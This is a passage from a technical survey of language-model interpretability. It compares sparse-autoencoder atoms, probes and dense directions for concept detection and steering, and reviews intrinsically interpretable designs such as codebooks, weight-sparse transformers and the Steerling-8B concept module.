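| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE atom selected with the 144 texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE atom with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |

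Atoms seem to perform poorly at detection mainly because their labels are bad. Selecting an atom using labelled texts rather than its published label raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, although counting words did almost as well. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

Better selection did not improve steering, and the linear probe detected concepts very well but steered poorly. A vector that detects a concept well isn't necessarily a good one to add to an activation. In the earlier example of absorption, an encoder could use $a-b$ to detect animals other than dogs. Adding that vector would promote animals in general but also suppress dogs.

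A later study selected atoms more carefully and got much better steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, whose users had tagged them with topics such as "baseball". They worked in four steps:

1. For each post, find the share of tokens on which an atom is active.
2. Predict a tag whenever this share exceeds a threshold, and score how well the predictions match the real tags.
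3. Discard tags with too few posts, and atoms that score poorly on a measure of their effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of atom and tag from each forum.

On several forums, the selected atoms steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model. The SAEs in AxBench scored below 0.2. Prompting still did better overall, but most of the gap disappeared on the rating for including the concept. Dropping the measure of output effects from step 3 made little difference, so matching atoms to tags evidently mattered more.

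The result shows that some atoms steer well, but not that a typical concept has such an atom. Jørgensen and Hansen chose 50 pairs from a dictionary of about 131,000 atoms, while AxBench sampled its concepts at random. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier. The LoRA score came from the old, apparently harder concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products. Researchers can use it to confirm that a label describes what an atom does.

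Dense directions had a much larger advantage in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. The benchmark has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score, from 0 to 100, combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant it is. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a dense difference of means scored 84.5 and one based on SAE codes scored 42.3. Prompting the model to use the language scored about 67.

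Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the dense direction used layer 20 while the SAE used layer 25, and that SAEs were available for only five layers. The comparison therefore can't show that the dictionary itself caused the gap. But layer 20 was one of those five, so a missing SAE there can't be the explanation. The best strength for the SAE is also unclear, because *CLaS-Bench* gives it as 5 in one place and 15 in another.

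The SAE edit kept the reconstruction error, so the kind of damage in the numerical example doesn't explain the result either. But the SAE direction itself may have been incomplete. Decoding the difference between two mean codes gives the difference between two mean reconstructions, which omits any part of the difference between French and German that lies in the error. The dense direction includes that part.

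### Dictionaries built from labels

When atoms give poor control over a network's behaviour, the SAE could have learned the wrong atoms, or there could be no small set of vectors that would work. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) separated these possibilities by using a dictionary built from labels as a benchmark.

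They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first. A supervised dictionary has one atom for each value of each attribute, so it approximates an activation as

$$h\approx\bar h+u_{\text{once = Mary}}+u_{\text{twice = John}}+u_{\text{Mary first}},$$

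where $\bar h$ is the average activation. To make the model treat the sentence as if it were about Alice instead of Mary, one subtracts the atom for Mary and adds the atom for Alice.

Makelov and colleagues then put supervised dictionaries and SAEs through three tests:

- **Reconstruction:** the model should still do the task when it receives only the reconstructions, and should fail when it receives only the average reconstruction plus the error.
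- **Control:** changing a few atoms should have the same effect as changing the name in the sentence.
- **Interpretation:** the inputs that activate an atom should match a simple description in terms of the attributes.

In the control test, an algorithm searches for the atoms to remove and add that bring each sentence's activation as close as possible to the altered sentence's activation, regardless of what the atoms mean. A dictionary that splits "Mary" over several atoms can therefore still pass, but the algorithm has to change more atoms.

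The supervised dictionaries did very well on all three tests. The SAEs also had interpretable atoms for the task, but controlled the model less well. SAEs trained only on sentences of this type needed fewer changes per edit than SAEs trained on general web text, but both did worse than the supervised dictionaries. Makelov and colleagues attributed some of the SAEs' weaker performance to two problems with SAE training. When two attributes were present together, the SAE tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. It also split binary attributes into many atoms with no clear interpretation.

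So for this task, a few readable vectors are enough to describe and control the activations, and the SAEs' weaker control comes from how they learn their atoms. The experiment covers only one simple task in a small model, where people already knew the relevant attributes. Its results might also understate the quality of a dictionary that describes the task accurately in terms nobody thought of, although the control test reduces this risk.

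### Edits that work by the wrong route

Even an edit that changes the answer as intended may not show how the network normally produces it. Makelov and others made this argument in separate work, and Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate it as follows. Suppose the activation is (2, 0, 1) for input A and (0, 0, 0) for input B, and the rest of the network adds the second and third entries. The output is 1 for A and 0 for B, entirely because of the third entry. The first entry also differs between the inputs, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second entry could affect the output, but it is zero for both inputs.

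If we replace B's component along the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ with A's, B's component changes from 0 to $\sqrt2$. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, the same as A's. The edit transfers a signal from the entry that the network ignores to the entry that is normally unused. The third entry, which normally determines the output, has not changed, so the result could mislead a researcher into concluding that the network uses $v$ to distinguish the inputs.

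Testing the two parts of $v$ separately shows the problem. Copying only A's first entry into B gives (2, 0, 0), and copying only the second gives (0, 0, 0). Neither change affects the output, but copying the third entry does.

Removing an atom can also wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use it. If the network computes the same thing in two places, the removal may have no effect because the other computation compensates. These mistakes matter when someone presents a successful edit as an explanation of the network, but not for steering, as long as the edit works and has few side effects.

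### When nobody knows what to look for

These comparisons all begin with a known concept. A probe or a difference of means needs labelled examples, so it can only find what someone has thought to label. An SAE needs no labels and produces a long list of candidate features, which people can search for things they did not expect. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend dense methods for known targets and consider SAEs more attractive for discovery and for comparisons across many questions.

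In their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found atoms related to deception, flattery, power-seeking and security flaws in code. Some were active on both insecure code and abstract discussions of security flaws. Changing the atoms' coefficients changed the model's output in ways that fitted their labels. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into the existence of these atoms, since a model can represent lying without ever lying.

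Kantamneni and colleagues provide a better example of a discovery that others could check, even though their main results were unfavourable to SAEs. They studied CoLA, a standard set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One atom seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, with an AUROC of 0.76 against the labels. When they read the sentences where the atom and the labels disagreed, they found that many of those labelled grammatical were clearly ungrammatical.

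They asked three language models to judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the true error rate may be lower than 25%, but both checks suggest that the dataset has many errors. The atom led Kantamneni and colleagues to look for these errors, but they later found that ordinary logistic regression would have exposed the same ones.

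The atom also classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy across all sentences, so the atom must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

They found a flaw in another dataset in a similar way. The task was to distinguish text written by people from text written by ChatGPT, and an atom that responded mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, while the human ones more often ended with a space. Here too, a dense probe could have revealed the problem, but only after they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text to see what activated it, whereas the SAE atom already had a description. A dictionary also separates several clues that a single probe would combine into one direction.

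Atoms can also help compare models. If a dictionary trained before fine-tuning encodes a model's activations on the same texts before and after fine-tuning, the atoms whose activity changed most are clues to what the training did. This works best for changes in how the model uses existing concepts, because a concept learned during fine-tuning may have no atom in the dictionary. Gallifant and colleagues predicted whether Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly, and atoms from the smaller 2B model worked about as well as the 9B model's own. This may only be because the same questions are difficult for both models.

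The reusable vocabulary an SAE provides is a weaker reason to use one than it once was. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each synthetic training text, so at 144 texts per concept, labelled data for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. They used such data to build dictionaries with as many dense directions as an SAE has atoms, and adding a concept doesn't require retraining the other directions. But their list of concepts came from the labels of SAE atoms. Someone who finds an interesting atom can do the same on a smaller scale, by collecting examples of the concept it suggests and computing a dense direction from them.

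## Training language models whose parts can be read

The language-model dictionaries described so far were all learned from networks that had already been trained, and those networks may not use the dictionary atoms in their computations. The alternative is to constrain a network during training so that people can read the parts it uses. This constraint may make the network itself predict less accurately or require more computation.

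### Codebooks in place of activations

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) puts dictionaries inside transformers, so that later computation receives only the reconstruction. For each activation, the bottleneck selects the $k$ atoms with the highest cosine similarity and passes on their sum, so every coefficient is either 0 or 1. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and $k=1$, the activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). The output no longer shows how strongly each atom was present, but a reader only has to explain when an atom is on.

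They added these codebooks to pretrained models and continued training on the original task. Choosing the closest atoms is not differentiable, so they used an approximate gradient that updates only the chosen atoms. A second loss kept the atoms near the activations they replaced. Training only the codebooks worked much worse, so the rest of the network evidently has to adapt to the bottleneck.

Their first test used sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. They did not expect 128 neurons per layer to represent every state separately along with everything else. Some atoms picked out single states with an average precision of 97%, compared with 71% for the best neurons. Swapping in another state's atoms made the model predict as if it were in that state. However, the model they analysed used one atom at a time and produced valid transitions only 64% of the time, compared with 97%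 for the original model. With 128 atoms at a time, the figure rose to 96%, but such codes are much harder to read.

On Wikipedia articles, a model with 410 million parameters predicted 50.5% of tokens correctly without codebooks and 46.7% with eight atoms per attention head. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters scored 46.8%, so the codebooks reduced accuracy about as much as removing three-fifths of the parameters. Tamkin and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of loss modest.

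### Layers derived from sparse coding

CRATE, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a transformer in the form of an unrolled network. Each layer has two steps. The attention step moves the tokens' vectors towards several low-dimensional subspaces, one per head, and each head uses a single matrix where an ordinary transformer has separate query, key and value matrices. An ISTA step with non-negative codes then replaces the feedforward block:

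$$z\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z+\eta D^\top(z-Dz)-\eta\lambda\big).$$

The token's vector $z$ is both the point to encode and the first guess at its code. The next layer receives the new code.

This design specifies each matrix's role, as a subspace or a dictionary, but not what each atom means. Training made Deep K-SVD's codes dense, so the sparsity of a trained CRATE model needs checking too. Most work on CRATE concerns images. The language versions have been roughly the size of GPT-2 Small, so they provide little evidence of what a large language model would lose by using this design.

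### A few active neurons at a time

A simpler constraint limits how many neurons can be active. An early attempt used an activation function called SoLU, in which strongly active neurons suppressed weakly active ones. Barez and colleagues report that more neurons became readable, but that the weak activations still carried a mixture of features, which a later normalisation step could amplify.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, closed this loophole by setting all but the largest activations to exactly zero. Their main model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each feedforward layer has 8,192 neurons, and at most eight are active for any token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight columns of its weight matrix, each multiplied by an activation. This is a sparse code over a dictionary that the network itself uses, so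 there is no reconstruction error.

In a detection test on 100 neurons, a language model working from their descriptions was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 67% for one with the same width. (Neurons in ordinary models may be easier to read from their outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.)

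The sparse model's main drawback is its width. It needed eight times as many feedforward neurons as the ordinary model to reach the same loss. Across 35 small models, the loss was roughly proportional to $M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$, where $M$ is the relative width and $K$ the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width. Korznikov and colleagues think larger models could accommodate the extra width, but they tested the formula only on tiny ones. The network must also compute all 8,192 readings to find the eight largest, which limits how much computation the inactive neurons save.

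The model allows an unusually direct test of SAEs because its true atoms are known even though its data are real text. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one feedforward layer, giving it the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. Its normalised squared error was only 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a true atom and its closest match was 0.47. For comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would average about 0.24. A transcoder, a similar dictionary trained to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and against other SAE types. This evidence favours transcoders for finding the units of a feedforward layer, although even the transcoder's matches were far from exact.

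### Weights that are mostly zero

Even when activations are sparse, each neuron can connect to every dimension of the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) limits the connections instead. The linear layer that measured "dog" and "red" shows why this might help. If each unit has one non-zero input weight, rotating the units by 45 degrees doubles the number of non-zero weights without changing the network's outputs. A limit on that number therefore favours the unrotated, readable version.

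Gao and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code as follows:

1. Take an ordinary optimisation step on all the weights, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, gradually lowering the number of entries kept during the first half of training.

A weight that step 2 removes can return later, because step 1 still updates it. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. The researchers also forced three-quarters of the activations to zero, which helped somewhat, but zeroing many more made the results worse.

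They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. Their pruning method gives every node an on-off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation. Gradient descent searches for the fewest nodes that keep the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

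The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model with similar pretraining loss. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records which kind it is. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so Gao and colleagues think a person could have worked out this circuit without knowing the task.

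Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the preceding tokens, and compares the average with a threshold. This method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket over 10 tokens. The complete model did make this mistake on long nested lists. It also made errors when a comment before the list contained an unmatched bracket, as expected from the circuit. These successful predictions are stronger evidence than the circuit's size, but they cover only one of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues studied by hand, all chosen because they seemed simple.

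### Capability, size and compute

Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger improved this trade-off. When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of weights but kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, both the predictions and the circuits improved, since each neuron then had fewer connections. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. They have not managed to preserve readability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

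Computation is the larger obstacle. The sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units for block multiplication are about 16 times faster than the general-purpose units that suit scattered weights. Training also has to compute gradients for the zero weights to decide which should become non-zero again.

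Better software could reduce the penalty, but Gao and colleagues expect that these models will never be as efficient as ordinary ones and are unlikely to reach the frontier of capability. Realistically, they are useful as small models for research. A post about the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls having to train special models a downside that the researchers accept because the circuits are so clean.

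### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the complete model performs it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated much of the original result on models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits for two tasks, but the advantage was weaker and less consistent for a third.

Drori then ran the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model should predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The method found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The difference in size is reassuring, but the model had presumably never learned the nonsense task, so pruning must have assembled that circuit from parts with other purposes.

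Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender. Drori pruned the model on such sentences 100 times with different random seeds and tested the successful circuits on pairs of the same gender. Many gave almost no probability to the right pronoun, while the complete model gave it 81% on average.

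Drori's method set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, and Drori suspects it may also have made them less faithful. The experiments therefore do not refute the circuits for strings and brackets, and Drori attributes the problem to the pruning rather than to sparse training. But they mean that the 16-fold reduction measures how few connections can perform a task, which may be fewer than the model normally uses. Repeating the comparison with a stricter pruning method would show how much of the reduction remains.

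### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when a single weight matters, so they did not have to choose tasks. They set one non-zero weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and showed those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

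Let $L_0$ be the complete model's loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss when the weight works only where rule $f$ applies. A rule's recovery and score are

$$r(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{score}(f)=\min\big(r(f),\,1-r(\text{not }f)\big).$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 1, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead cuts the increase to 8, the opposite rule's recovery is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all tokens. The stricter test required the average score on ten new samples of text to pass reliably.

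| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on short stories give the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. (The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which does not match these results.) The dense models' scores depended much more than the sparse models' on which text the researchers used, so the gap would have looked far smaller without the new samples.

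Sparse training makes the average non-zero weight easier to explain, but it doesn't increase the number of explainable non-zero weights. The sparse story model keeps about 2% of its weights, so its reliably explained weights amount to about 0.2% of all positions in the matrices, compared with 1.5% in the dense model. The sparse model's advantage is that it has far fewer non-zero weights to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zeros as trivially interpretable, and so conclude that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have explanations.

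The explanations are also shallow. Most rules check the current token or its neighbours, and they predict when a weight matters but not what it computes. Some unexplained weights may follow patterns that these rules can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models would be more useful if their circuits also explained ordinary dense models. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a bridge before every attention and feedforward block. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. A bridge works like an SAE whose code is the sparse model's residual stream.

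Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

The researchers tested the bridges with two edits. In the first, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, translated the change through the decoder and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The second edit, which concerned whether a line of code should end in a colon, also had the expected effect, but it was weaker.

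This shows that the bridges can translate a direction that controls the dense model's behaviour, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Two models can represent the type of quotation mark in similar ways but compute or use it differently. The difference in mean activations between single- and double-quoted strings might have steered the dense model just as well. A better test would translate each step of the sparse circuit and check whether the dense model's steps depend on one another in the same way.

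Some indirect evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, and mostly the same tokens are difficult for both kinds of model. But models can share weaknesses for different reasons, and Gao and colleagues call their work on bridges preliminary.

### Concepts with names

None of these constraints determines what a part will mean, so people still have to label the parts after training. A concept bottleneck starts with a list of named concepts, which the network must predict and then use to compute its output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this often lowers accuracy, because the list may omit information the task requires.

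The largest language model of this kind reported by late 2026 appears to be Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it avoids forcing everything through named concepts. Between the last transformer layer and the output, a module rebuilds the hidden state as

$$\bar h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon .$$

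The vectors $K_i$ are atoms for named concepts, the $U_j$ are atoms for unnamed concepts that the model learns by itself, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

To train the named atoms, Madsen and colleagues built a library of over 33,000 concepts and a small model that labeled which ones occurred in each of about 11 billion passages. One loss trains Steerling-8B to predict these labels, and others train the unnamed atoms to represent what the named ones leave out. Early in training, the module often receives the labels instead of its own predictions, so that the named coefficients don't start carrying unrelated information.

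This approach adds much less overhead than sparse weights. The module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. By the usual rough estimates, labelling the text took about 3% as much computation as training on it, not counting building the library. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, and found a small penalty that stayed constant over three orders of magnitude of compute.

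Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. On average, it scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The result is respectable, but those models also differed in data and design. For example, Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens a block at a time, while most language models predict one token after another. The smaller models trained with and without the module are therefore better evidence of how much the concepts reduce performance.

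The penalty is small partly because the module constrains little of the network. Everything below it is a transformer without named parts. A reader can see that a concept such as "academic publishing" raised a word's score, but not how the earlier layers detected that concept. Even at the output, part of the score can come from unnamed concepts. One of the paper's measures of interpretability is the share of the output that passes through concepts, but it counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a model that used no named concepts could still get a perfect result.

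Suppressing a named atom can also have side effects. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed the publishing concept by subtracting its vector's contribution from the output, words that pointed the opposite way, such as "problem" and "breakpoints", became more likely, so they had to restrict the subtraction to words that the concept favoured. The atom's label correctly described the words it promoted but did not cover the words it made less likely.
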